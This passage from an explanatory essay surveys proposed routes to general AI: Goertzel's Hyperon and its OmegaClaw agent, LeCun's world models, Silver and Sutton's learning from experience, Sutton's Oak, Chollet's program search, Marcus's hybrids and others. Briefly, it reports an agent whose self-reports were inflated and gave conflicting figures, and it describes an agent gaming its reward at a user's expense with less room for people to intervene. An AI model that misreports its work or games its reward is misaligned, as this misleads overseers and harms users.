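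PLN can also reverse a link using Bayes' rule. For example, the share of music readers who play an instrument is $0.9 \times 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.6$. PLN can combine reversal with deduction to generalise from examples and suggest explanations for observations.

### Choosing what to think about

The rules of PLN determine what follows from an inference step, but not which step to take. If there are 100 possible inferences at each point, there are $100^6$, or a trillion, possible six-step arguments. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 12 days to check them all. For ten-step arguments, it would need about 3 million years. Goertzel and colleagues call choosing which steps to take the biggest challenge for PLN and for every other logical reasoning system.

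Their first answer is economic attention allocation (ECAN), which is unrelated to attention in transformers. It gives each atom a short-term and a long-term importance value and treats them like money:

- An atom earns importance when a process uses it to pursue one of the system's goals, and it pays a kind of rent to stay prominent.
- Importance spreads along links between atoms that have tended to matter at the same time. In a simplified case, an atom might pass on 20 units along two links with weights of 3 and 1, giving 15 units to one neighbour and 5 to the other.
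- Atoms above a threshold form the attentional focus, which serves as the system's working memory. Reasoning concentrates on them.

In 2016 Goertzel, Misgana Belachew, Matthew Iklé and Gino Yu tested this at an AGI conference. They let attention values decide which inferences PLN would try, and raised the importance of surprising conclusions. The system reached meaningful conclusions in far fewer steps than without attention. However, they described their test as a very simple inference problem, and the explosion is worst on hard ones. Developers of the older version of OpenCog have since moved away from part of this attention system, and OpenCog lists a data-routing component as the replacement for its "attention bank".

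The second answer is to learn from experience. The system would solve easy problems, search the records for sequences of steps that worked, and use those patterns on slightly harder problems. Nil Geisweiller, PLN's lead developer, points out that a system can learn to tell success from failure only after it has succeeded at least once. Reinforcement learning for LLMs has the same difficulty, but a model already trained on a great deal of human text can produce the first successes. Goertzel and colleagues suggest using this advantage by translating LLMs' chains of reasoning into PLN and searching the translations for patterns. They expect this to help least with formal reasoning, where they thought LLMs did poorly.

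### New programs and new concepts

The Atomspace also needs procedures and ideas that nobody has supplied. OpenCog's method for evolving programs, MOSES, comes from Moshe Looks's doctoral research in the 2000s. A researcher might use it to find a rule that predicts which patients will respond to a drug:

1. MOSES starts with a very simple program and identifies places where it could add or change a condition, such as "gene X is active".
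2. It tries many combinations of changes and scores each resulting program on the patient data.
3. It works out which changes tend to occur together in the best programs and uses this to generate new candidates.
4. The best of these becomes the next starting point.

MOSES also simplifies each program to a standard form, so it spends less time on programs that look different but do the same thing. The result is a short rule that a doctor can read. But somebody has to supply the score, and the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length.

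Concept blending creates a new node from selected parts of two existing ones. "House" might have links for having residents and standing on land, and "boat" links for floating and moving. Blending them could produce a houseboat, which has residents and floats, or a boathouse, which stands on land and holds boats. Most blends are useless, and it is hard to tell which are worth keeping. A system could check whether a new concept shortens other statements or improves predictions, but this again requires a search.

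### Cognitive synergy, followed through one problem

Goertzel proposes to manage these searches, which grow explosively, through cognitive synergy. When one method gets stuck, the system translates its unfinished work into a form that another method can use. For example, if PLN has no rule connecting two facts, MOSES can search the data for one. PLN can then test the new rule against everything else in the Atomspace, while ECAN keeps both methods focused on the relevant atoms. Goertzel claims that the methods will prune one another's searches enough to make hard problems manageable. The 2016 experiment supports this claim for one pair of methods on one easy problem.

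Goertzel and colleagues describe how Hyperon might solve a university physics problem. A telescope has a mirror 6.5 metres wide and an effective focal length of 72 metres. A planet has an angular diameter of 45 arcseconds. How wide is its image, in centimetres? Their plan divides the work among an LLM, PLN and an algebra program, and in practice the steps could look like this:

1. The LLM translates the question into logical statements about the telescope and the planet, and a query with a variable for the width of the image.
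2. PLN searches for a rule that ends in an image width. The Atomspace contains one, taken from textbooks that the LLM translated earlier: for small angles, the width is the focal length times the angle in radians.
3. ECAN raises the importance of the focal length and the angle, which appear in the rule. The width of the mirror doesn't, so it fades from attention.
4. PLN finds that the angle is in the wrong unit and passes the calculation to the algebra program. The angle is about 0.000218 radians, and $72 \times 0.000218 = 0.0157$ metres, or 1.57 centimetres.
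5. The LLM puts the answer into a sentence.

Every step leaves a record that a person or another program can check. But Goertzel and colleagues present this as a proposal and don't report that Hyperon has solved the problem. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 was good at questions like this one by September 2023.

They therefore gave harder examples that GPT-4 had failed to solve, such as finding every sequence of more than two primes in which each is 10 larger than the last. GPT-4 missed the one non-obvious step, which is that one of $n$, $n+10$ and $n+20$ is always divisible by 3. If all three are prime, that number must be 3 itself, so the only solution is 3, 13, 23. Reasoning models have since become very good at competition problems of this type, so Hyperon's solving them would no longer show that it offers something extra.

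### The language model as a neural space

Hyperon allows several kinds of store besides the standard Atomspace, as long as each can answer the same kind of query. A neural space is a neural network wrapped in software that lets it answer these queries. When a MeTTa program sends the query `(capital-of France $x)`, an ordinary Atomspace searches for a matching atom, while a neural space built on an LLM turns the query into an English question and converts the LLM's answer back into `(capital-of France Paris)`. PLN can store that statement with low confidence until other evidence supports it.

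A closer connection would link atoms to the network's internal activity. After seeing many pictures labelled "cat", the system could learn which pattern of activity in a vision network corresponds to the atom for "cat". After learning many such links, it could guess new ones from few or no labelled pictures.

The LLM can also learn from PLN's reasoning. PLN could derive conclusions that are in none of the training text, and the LLM could write them out as ordinary sentences. Developers could then train the LLM on those sentences, though it would also learn any conclusions that PLN had got wrong through a bad independence assumption.

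Potapov argues for this arrangement over an LLM that only calls tools. He says an LLM asked to play chess can hand the game to a chess program, but it can't direct that program to checkmate with a rook or to move the same type of piece on two boards at once. The LLM has no information about what is happening inside the chess program. This example illustrates Goertzel's argument for a hub with a shared representation.

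The argument is weaker now that models write programs. A coding agent could list the legal moves on both boards, keep only those that use the same piece, and have the chess program evaluate them. Doing this would create a shared representation for that one task, so Hyperon's advantage would have to come from keeping and reusing such representations across thousands of tasks.

### The record since 2008

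Goertzel's first large attempt, Webmind, was a network of software agents that he hoped to run across the internet in the late 1990s. His next, Novamente, put the agents' knowledge into one Atomspace. In 2008 the team released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog. It was hard to use and scale, and when developers connected it to a neural-network library, OpenCog was much slower than the networks. Around 2020 they decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

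The published results from these years come from individual parts of the design. In one of the clearest, a 2014 study in *PLOS ONE*, Chris Poulin and colleagues, including Goertzel, used evolutionary program learning to estimate suicide risk from doctors' notes. They compared three groups of 70 American veterans: those who had died by suicide, those who had used mental health services, and those who had done neither. Models based on words and phrases in the notes classified the veterans with about 65% accuracy or more. The study passed peer review and gives others a benchmark to try to beat, but the accuracy is modest and the sample was small. It used MOSES without PLN or ECAN, so it is not evidence for cognitive synergy.

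Other researchers on the project used PLN to infer biological relationships from the text of research papers and to help a virtual dog learn to play fetch. In 2023 Geisweiller and Hedra Yusuf described an agent that used PLN to pursue simple goals in small environments, including Minecraft. These are real but narrow uses of the methods, and many of the papers appeared at conferences run by the society Goertzel chairs, where reviewers are more sympathetic to the approach than most AI researchers.

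OpenCog's use in robots attracted more publicity. Developers used it in some of the software for Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot Sophia, and for the semantics and memory of Grace, a robot designed for elder care. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recalls taking pains to explain that Sophia was less savvy and self-aware than she seemed, and says many people didn't listen. Grace's conversation also depended on LLMs with custom prompts, so a good conversation with her doesn't show what OpenCog contributed.

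Rejuve Biotech, a related company, has been studying flies that live five to eight times as long as usual. It planned to use PLN to work out which causes of their long lives might also apply to people. The team chose this problem because the data are too scarce for ordinary deep learning, which makes it a sensible place to look for an advantage from PLN. As of 2023, the PLN work was still a plan and had produced no results for people.

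Hyperon's developers tested a distributed version of the Atomspace with 300 million atoms on five servers. They called the response times "encouraging" but published no times in the 2023 paper. Potapov says Hyperon will need to hold at least as much information as an LLM takes in. The LLM Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times the number of atoms in the test. The comparison is rough because an atom can hold more than a token, but the gap is very large.

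In 2023, before Hyperon's first trial release, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the system lacked many aspects of a one-year-old child's intelligence. They gave no benchmark scores. The trial release followed in spring 2024. Goertzel presented Hyperon as a practical path to AGI at a conference in Reykjavik (*OpenCog Hyperon*, 2025). Late that year he released a white paper combining Hyperon with PRIMUS, according to a report of the announcement by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (*SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS*, 2025).

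### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw appeared in 2026 and is the first Hyperon product that ordinary users can easily talk to. It is a continuously running agent that uses an LLM for conversation and an Atomspace for long-term memory and reasoning. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. According to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the control loop is still about that short, and an agent can inspect and change it. SingularityNET's *OmegaClaw Core* describes the software as experimental.

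Goertzel's most detailed account of it is about an agent named Max Botnick. Goertzel had used several LLMs to write a 30-page mathematical paper on when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent system. The agent objected that the paper's main argument assumed a system could detect its own inconsistencies. In an earlier exercise, the agent had recorded seven beliefs about itself and had not noticed that some were inflated until a colleague challenged them. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about audits that run on a schedule, whether or not the system suspects a problem. The agent then matched the theorem's terms to parts of its own software.

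The objection was good, and the agent drew on its stored history to make it, but its figures are inconsistent. It first wrote that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that the colleague's challenge had exposed them. Later it wrote that the colleague had caught two of seven, and used that fraction, 0.286, as an estimate for the theorem. Goertzel quotes both messages without noting the discrepancy. He also writes in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself, but in the last message he quotes, the agent reported that the new audits were not yet running in its main loop.

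The story also doesn't show what the Atomspace added, since an LLM with ordinary notes about the earlier exercise might have raised the same objection. Goertzel says the agent is not human-level AGI and makes only light use of Hyperon. It still lacks sophisticated control of inference, creative concept formation and the planned connections between atoms and the LLM's internal activity. These parts of the design are supposed to distinguish it from an LLM with a harness.

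### Money and tokens

OpenCog's early supporters included the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Hanson Robotics, Jeffrey Epstein's foundation, and Google's summer programme for student programmers. Since then, its largest known source of support has been cryptocurrency. In December 2017, SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling a token that people can use to pay for AI services on its platform. In 2024, it agreed to merge the token with those of two other blockchain projects and announced plans to spend $53 million on computers for AGI research.

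Goertzel fairly points out that his approach has never had the kind of funding the LLM laboratories have. The 2017 token sale raised about a third of what Altman said it cost to train GPT-4, and that money also had to pay for building the marketplace. But news about Hyperon can affect the price of the token that funds it, which gives the project a reason to announce progress early, so its announcements need more outside checking than a university group's would.

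### Why there has been no decisive result

Nearly 30 years after Webmind, Goertzel's approach has produced no result comparable to what GPT-4 did in its first week. He blames small budgets and infrastructure that arrived too late. Webmind needed computers and networks that didn't exist in the 1990s, and he thinks learning to control inference only needed more data and processing power. He also accepts some of the blame, saying the project "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers, partly because OpenCog was never easy to use.

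Neural networks are the best precedent for this defence. Researchers worked on them for decades before they had enough data and computing power to succeed. But neural networks were already reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s, and their results improved visibly as they grew. Hyperon has no published curve showing that it gets better at anything as its Atomspace grows. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether more resources would help.

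Another objection is that people designed too much of the system. Sutton's bitter lesson, that general methods using more computation eventually overtake hand-built knowledge, counts against a plan with separate mechanisms for attention, logic and concepts. Goertzel never wanted to write the knowledge in by hand, which is why he found the rule-based AI of the 1970s absurd. In Hyperon, people write the first versions of the methods, and the system is supposed to learn better ones. But Potapov lists brittleness as one of Hyperon's two main unsolved challenges, and brittleness often comes from hand-made representations and rules. The objection will be much weaker if Hyperon can replace its designers' rules with better ones it has learned.

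OmegaClaw poses the most serious difficulty, because the LLM may end up doing most of the reasoning. LLMs were far from the core of the 2023 plan, but in OmegaClaw the LLM handles the conversation, and Goertzel describes the Hyperon part as a "thin but real" layer. OmegaClaw therefore seems close to the LLM-centred hybrids that he ruled out in 2023 as a route to AGI. If it became an AGI in its present form, this would probably count against his claim about LLMs.

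LLMs may also end up building Hyperon. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel reports that many people at the 2026 AGI conference were asking groups of coding agents to turn his papers into a working AGI. He thinks that mixing dozens of methods at once would fail, because each takes a long time to tune before it works at scale. He proposes that agents add one mechanism at a time, measure its effect, and keep it only if it helps.

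In 2023 Goertzel and his colleagues thought formal logic engines clearly outperformed LLMs at long chains of scientific and mathematical reasoning, but LLMs now write proofs in Lean. Hyperon could still be useful for uncertain reasoning outside mathematics, where no program can verify the answer, but its developers would need to show that PLN's probabilities are more reliable than an LLM's.

### A test that could succeed or fail

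A design whose parts are supposed to work best together is hard to test, because its supporters can always blame a failure on a missing part. Goertzel considers the possibility that 20 mechanisms together could achieve something that no 19 of them could. He argues that any worthwhile mechanism should still improve some measurements when it is added, even if it makes others slightly worse, which makes his design testable before it is complete.

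He proposes running a system with every combination of the mechanisms under study. For logic ($X$) and attention ($Y$), with $S_0$ as the score with neither, the synergy is

$$S_{XY} - S_X - S_Y + S_0$$

Suppose the basic system scores 40, logic alone raises this to 45, and attention alone raises it to 43. If the gains simply added up, the score with both would be 48. A score of 60 would therefore mean a synergy of 12 points, while a score of 44 would mean that logic and attention interfered with each other.

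For Goertzel, gains on these tests have to hold on new problems with a different structure, the system's weakest abilities have to improve as well as its strongest, and the system should need less computation and human help. He says that one impressive demonstration or narrow benchmark win wouldn't be enough, which rules out the Max Botnick story as evidence. When he wrote this in 2026, his group had sketched a large set of test environments but didn't yet have a working battery of tests.

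Outsiders could begin by comparing three versions of OmegaClaw with the same LLM, tools and budget: one that saves its notes in text files, one that stores them in an Atomspace, and one that also uses PLN and ECAN. Each version would work for several months on unfamiliar tasks that build on one another. If the text-file version did as well as the full system, Hyperon's components would be adding little. The best result for Goertzel would be for the full system with a weak LLM to outperform a much stronger LLM with text files, by a margin that grew as the Atomspace filled.

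## Other proposed routes to general intelligence

Several other researchers agree with Goertzel that LLMs will not become AGI, but want to build something very different from Hyperon. LeCun, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, want systems to learn from video or from their own actions. Chollet and Marcus think LLMs lack explicit programs or symbols. Wang and Voss, who took part in the discussions that led to the name AGI, have worked on their own designs for decades. Some of these researchers are no longer short of money. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised more than a billion dollars, about ten times what Altman said it cost to train GPT-4.

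### LeCun's world models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen next, including the results of actions the system might take. LeCun thinks text contains too little about the physical world for a system to learn a good world model from it. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, at about 2 megabytes a second. The text used to train a large language model is about the same size, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. Much of what we see is repetitive, which weakens the comparison, but LeCun replies that a system can learn only from data with some redundancy.

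LeCun told *Wired* that LLMs are "becoming really good at generating code", a remark repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. But he denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considered LLMs a dead end in July.

One way to learn from video is to train a network to predict missing pixels. LeCun thinks this wastes effort, because no network can predict the position of every leaf on a tree. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the missing part. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used it at Meta to train a model on more than a million hours of internet video:

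1. A program cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder, a transformer with about a billion parameters, turns each visible block into a list of numbers.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, estimates the lists for the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip, and the training program compares its lists for the hidden blocks with the predictor's estimates.

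The loss is

$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ is the whole clip, $E$ and $\bar{E}$ are the first and second encoders, and $P$ is the predictor. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gave every block the same list, the loss would fall to zero but the network would learn nothing. To prevent this, the program sets the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first one's instead of training them directly.

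The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of how its gripper moved. This model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame if the arm makes a given movement. To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

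where $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the actions, $s$ is the gripper's state, and $z$ and $z_g$ represent the current view and the goal. Suppose that a representation had only two numbers, and that the goal was (5, 2). If the model predicted (4, 2) after a move to the right and (1, 5) after a move upwards, the distances would be 1 and 7, so the arm would move right. The real planner tries 800 random actions, concentrates on the best ones and repeats this ten times. After the arm moves, the planner starts again from a new camera image.

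Assran and colleagues tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, an earlier robot model that they had trained to imitate recorded movements. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
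| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2 team also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the pick-and-place task. This result supports LeCun's preference for abstract predictions, but the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a better-tuned version might do well.

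These tasks are a long way from general intelligence. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues write that errors accumulate when the model feeds its predictions back into itself, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. LeCun, a co-author, has argued for years that errors accumulate in LLMs too.

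His first answer is that a system can correct its course if it observes its surroundings again after every action, although a coding agent does the same when it runs its program and reads the result. His second is to arrange models in a hierarchy. For a trip from New York to Paris, a high-level model would predict the result of catching a plane, a lower one the result of hailing a taxi, and the lowest the result of moving a leg. This would shorten the plan at each level, but V-JEPA 2-AC has only one level, so its results don't show that a network can learn the others.

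AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in early 2026, before it had a product or a research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't release a product within months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In December 2025, LeCun and some of his future staff had published VL-JEPA, which handles both images and language. LeMagIT reports that VL-JEPA matched slightly larger models on visual tasks with about a third as many decoding operations, which is more a gain in efficiency than in ability.

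Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes May preprints from LeCun's circle as supporting JEPA's training target but showing that current models are still brittle. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), TechCrunch complained in September that world-model companies, including AMI, were too secretive. V-JEPA 2 therefore remains the best evidence for LeCun's approach that outsiders can examine in detail.

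### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that LLMs are limited by what they learn from, because a system that imitates human writing can reproduce many human abilities but can't get far beyond them. For example, an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To reach Newton's physics, people had to make predictions, run experiments and change their minds.

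Their proposed agent would learn from a continuous stream of its own actions and observations over years. They give the example of a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices:

- The user sets a goal, such as getting fitter.
- A neural network turns the goal into a reward by combining measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
- The agent predicts how different suggestions would affect these measurements, chooses one and learns from what happens.
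- The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the reward.

The last step matters because a bad reward could lead the agent to improve the numbers at the expense of the user's health. Silver and Sutton admit that trial and error doesn't guarantee a good reward, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues long-term goals by itself.

LLM developers already use reinforcement learning, in two forms that differ from this proposal.

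| | Human feedback (GPT-4) | Checkable problems (reasoning models) | Silver and Sutton's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | People's opinion of an answer | A program that checks the answer | Measured effects in the world |
| Length of one attempt | A reply | A problem or task | Months or years |
| When learning stops | Before release | Before release | Never |

Silver and Sutton object most strongly to human feedback, because an agent trained on it can't discover better strategies that its judges fail to recognise. They see reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as an early sign of the era they predict, and cite DeepSeek's work as an example. Unlike the agents Silver and Sutton predict, reasoning models still start from human text, practise on separate problems and then stop learning.

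The best results for learning from experience come from Silver's work at DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it beat the chess program Stockfish 155 times and lost six games. But a computer can simulate chess perfectly and always determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents never progressed to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. Experience in the physical world is also slow to gather, and a drug trial, for example, can take years.

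They think agents can now make that leap because LLMs have shown how to act on computers, where agents can gain experience quickly and with few resources. LLMs therefore have a bigger role in their argument than the essay's title suggests. The mathematical results of 2026 also fit the essay only partly. Models that had practised on checkable problems apparently went beyond existing human knowledge, but they had first been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

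Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion to build agents that learn in simulated environments, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Silver calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel" and wants systems that can keep learning without it. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its Nvidia chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

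Sutton disagrees with him about simulation. Sutton argued in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast by Ineffable investor Sequoia Capital, that the world is so much more complex than any mind or program that a simulation can contain only a tiny part of it. Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulators. Khurram Javed, Sutton's business partner, replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road. He wants agents to build their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go.

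### Sutton's Oak design

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, and Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes their long-term aim as an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The name comes from Sutton's design, Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. In NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton sets out five steps by which an agent would create its own abstractions. A household robot might go through them like this:

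1. It forms a new feature of its experience, such as whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that does so, such as pushing the handle until the door opens.
4. It learns a model of the option: this takes about five seconds, works nine times in ten and leaves the robot in the doorway.
5. It uses "open the door" as a single step in longer plans.

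The robot could then form features that depend on open doors, and so build up from muscle-like movements to errands, without anyone having to tell it which concepts to use. LeCun's hierarchy also needs this, but Sutton's proposal is more specific about where the levels would come from.

All of this requires a network that never stops learning. Ordinary networks have two problems with that. One is catastrophic forgetting, and the other is that over a long sequence of tasks they gradually lose the ability to learn. For the first, Sutton wants each weight $w_i$ to have its own step size $\alpha_i$:

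$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If two weights have a gradient of 2, a weight with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2, and one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002, so the second can preserve old knowledge while the first learns. Common training methods already scale steps according to recent gradients, but Sutton wants the network to learn which step sizes lead to good learning later.

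For the second problem, his group at the University of Alberta developed continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing the least useful units of a network with new random ones. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that it worked where standard training failed. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. With standard training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, while networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning well.

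Sutton says that forgetting, too, is "totally curable", but this experiment measured only whether a network could learn the next pair, not whether it remembered the earlier ones. He hopes to combine the two methods within a couple of years. The 20-watt agent is further off. Javed said that just storing its trillion parameters in today's memory chips would probably use more than 20 watts.

Sutton also claimed in the podcast that nobody in the field had learned a model of a world and then planned with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped to build, learned Go, chess and Atari games this way without being given the rules. V-JEPA 2-AC is another example. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system had found for itself. That version is much more defensible, and Oak has yet to demonstrate learning and planning with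 such a model.

### Searching for programs

Chollet thinks LLMs are good at abstraction based on similarity but weak at abstraction based on exact structure. A neural network measures how similar two things are, which works well for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. But two computer programs can look very similar and do completely different things, so finding the right one requires an exact search through possible structures. In 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had co-founded ARC Prize, started a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with this kind of search.

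Without guidance, such a search quickly becomes impractical. A language with 50 basic operations has $50^6$, or about 16 billion, programs of six steps. If a neural network could use the problem to pick the three most promising operations at each step, only $3^6$, or 729, programs would remain. The computer can run each of these on the examples and discard those that give wrong answers. When a program works, the computer saves its useful parts in a library, which makes later programs shorter and easier to find.

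Kevin Ellis and colleagues had already built a system that works like this, called DreamCoder, which they published in 2021. It started with only general-purpose operations and, given data for 60 laws and formulas from school physics, found programs for 93% of them. Along the way it created operations on vectors, which it then reused. But the researchers gave it neatly prepared examples, and nobody has shown that the method can build a library of operations large enough for everyday life.

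In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used GPT-4o to guide a search for programs that solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. He had it write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that produced the correct outputs. The system solved about 42% of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o scored about 5% when answering directly. The LLM could evidently propose good candidate programs even though it could not reliably find the rule on its own.

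The success of reasoning models is the most serious challenge to Chollet's programme. They now solve most of his first two sets of puzzles without a separate program search. When o3 made its breakthrough in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching for programs written as chains of thought instead of code. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If he is right, o3 supports his theory of what was missing, but it also shows that an LLM can supply it. His remaining argument is that a search through exact programs should need far fewer examples and much less computation.

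### Marcus's symbols, and hybrids that work

Marcus's diagnosis goes back to an experiment from the 1990s. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that ended in 0. When he gave it a number such as 1011, it output 1010. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy the input. In Marcus's terms, the person has learned an operation on a variable, which can stand for any input, while the network has learned a separate connection for each digit.

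Transformers are better at this. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described attention heads that find the last place where the current token appeared and copy what followed it. These heads work even on random sequences, so training can produce something much like a variable. Marcus can still point out that models break rules they can reproduce. For example, they sometimes make illegal chess moves even though their training data includes many explanations of the game.

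Marcus wants a system that keeps an explicit record of the people and things in a situation, their properties and their relations, and updates it as events happen. In chess, this record would be the board, and a program could check every move against it. He and LeCun both call for world models, but LeCun means learned lists of numbers, which people can't read directly. In 2020 Marcus proposed four parts for a more reliable AI: a combination of neural networks and symbols, a large store of partly built-in knowledge, tools for reasoning over it, and models of particular situations. He was still arguing for world models and neurosymbolic AI in 2026, as shown by the interviews he collected in *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*.

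He hasn't built such a system, so the best evidence comes from three hybrids at Google DeepMind.

**AlphaGeometry** (2024) pairs a symbolic engine with a language model that suggests additions to a diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model might add the midpoint of the base, which lets the engine show that the two halves are identical. The developers generated the training data without human proofs, by drawing random diagrams, deducing their properties and noting which extra points each proof needed. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the gold medallist average of 25.9, while GPT-4 solved none.

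**AlphaProof** (2024) combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning. It writes proofs in Lean, where their correctness is checked automatically, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. For a hard problem, it first generates variations and trains on them. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, finishing one point short of a gold medal. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

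**AlphaEvolve** (2025) improves computer programs. The LLM Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. It also found a way to schedule jobs that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

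These systems show that an exact checker can make a neural network's guesses much more useful. They are weaker evidence that general intelligence needs the rest of Marcus's design. None of them has a record of everyday situations or a large store of common sense, and each works only where a program can judge the result. A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, without a symbolic engine. Marcus could answer that mathematicians still rely on Lean to check the harder results of 2026, and that the models' training relies on it too.

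### Bengio and Hu, Wang, and Voss

In 2023 Bengio and his student Edward Hu argued that an LLM mixes up two things that should be separate: knowledge of how the world works, and the skill of drawing conclusions from it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a network needs millions of weights to play well. They therefore want a small world model, made of pieces that people could inspect, and a large neural network that learns to reason with it. The system would prefer the model $M$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $D$:

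$$\text{length}(M) + \text{length}(D \mid M)$$

This penalises a model that stores special cases. The large network would generate explanations in proportion to how well they fit the evidence, so the system would keep several theories when the evidence is thin. It could train on questions generated from the world model, without more human text.

Hu, Bengio and colleagues tested the training method on an LLM later that year. With only 50 worked examples of integer arithmetic, the method did much better than ordinary fine-tuning. They have not shown that a system can extract a concise model of the whole world from a large network, and it isn't obvious that such a model exists, since much of what people know about cooking or office politics may not compress into a few rules. In his 2023 paper, Goertzel discusses their proposal alongside Hyperon as a way to include LLMs in a broader AGI design.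 Bengio has since turned to a related project, an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. He is working on it at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 with about $30 million.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. On this view, an LLM's main fault is that it stops adapting after training. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which he has developed since the 1980s, treats every belief as open to revision. Like PLN, it gives each belief two numbers. In NARS these are a frequency (the share of the evidence that supports the belief) and a confidence, but neither is meant as an estimate of a true probability.

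Suppose that NARS believes "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It concludes that robins are animals with a confidence of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. It can also generalise from examples. From "robins are birds" and "robins can fly", it concludes that birds can fly, but with a confidence of only

$$\frac{0.81}{0.81 + 1} \approx 0.45$$

because one kind of bird is weak evidence. A single penguin would lower the frequency without breaking the system. NARS always has more to think about than it has time for, so it works on the most urgent beliefs and forgets the least useful ones.

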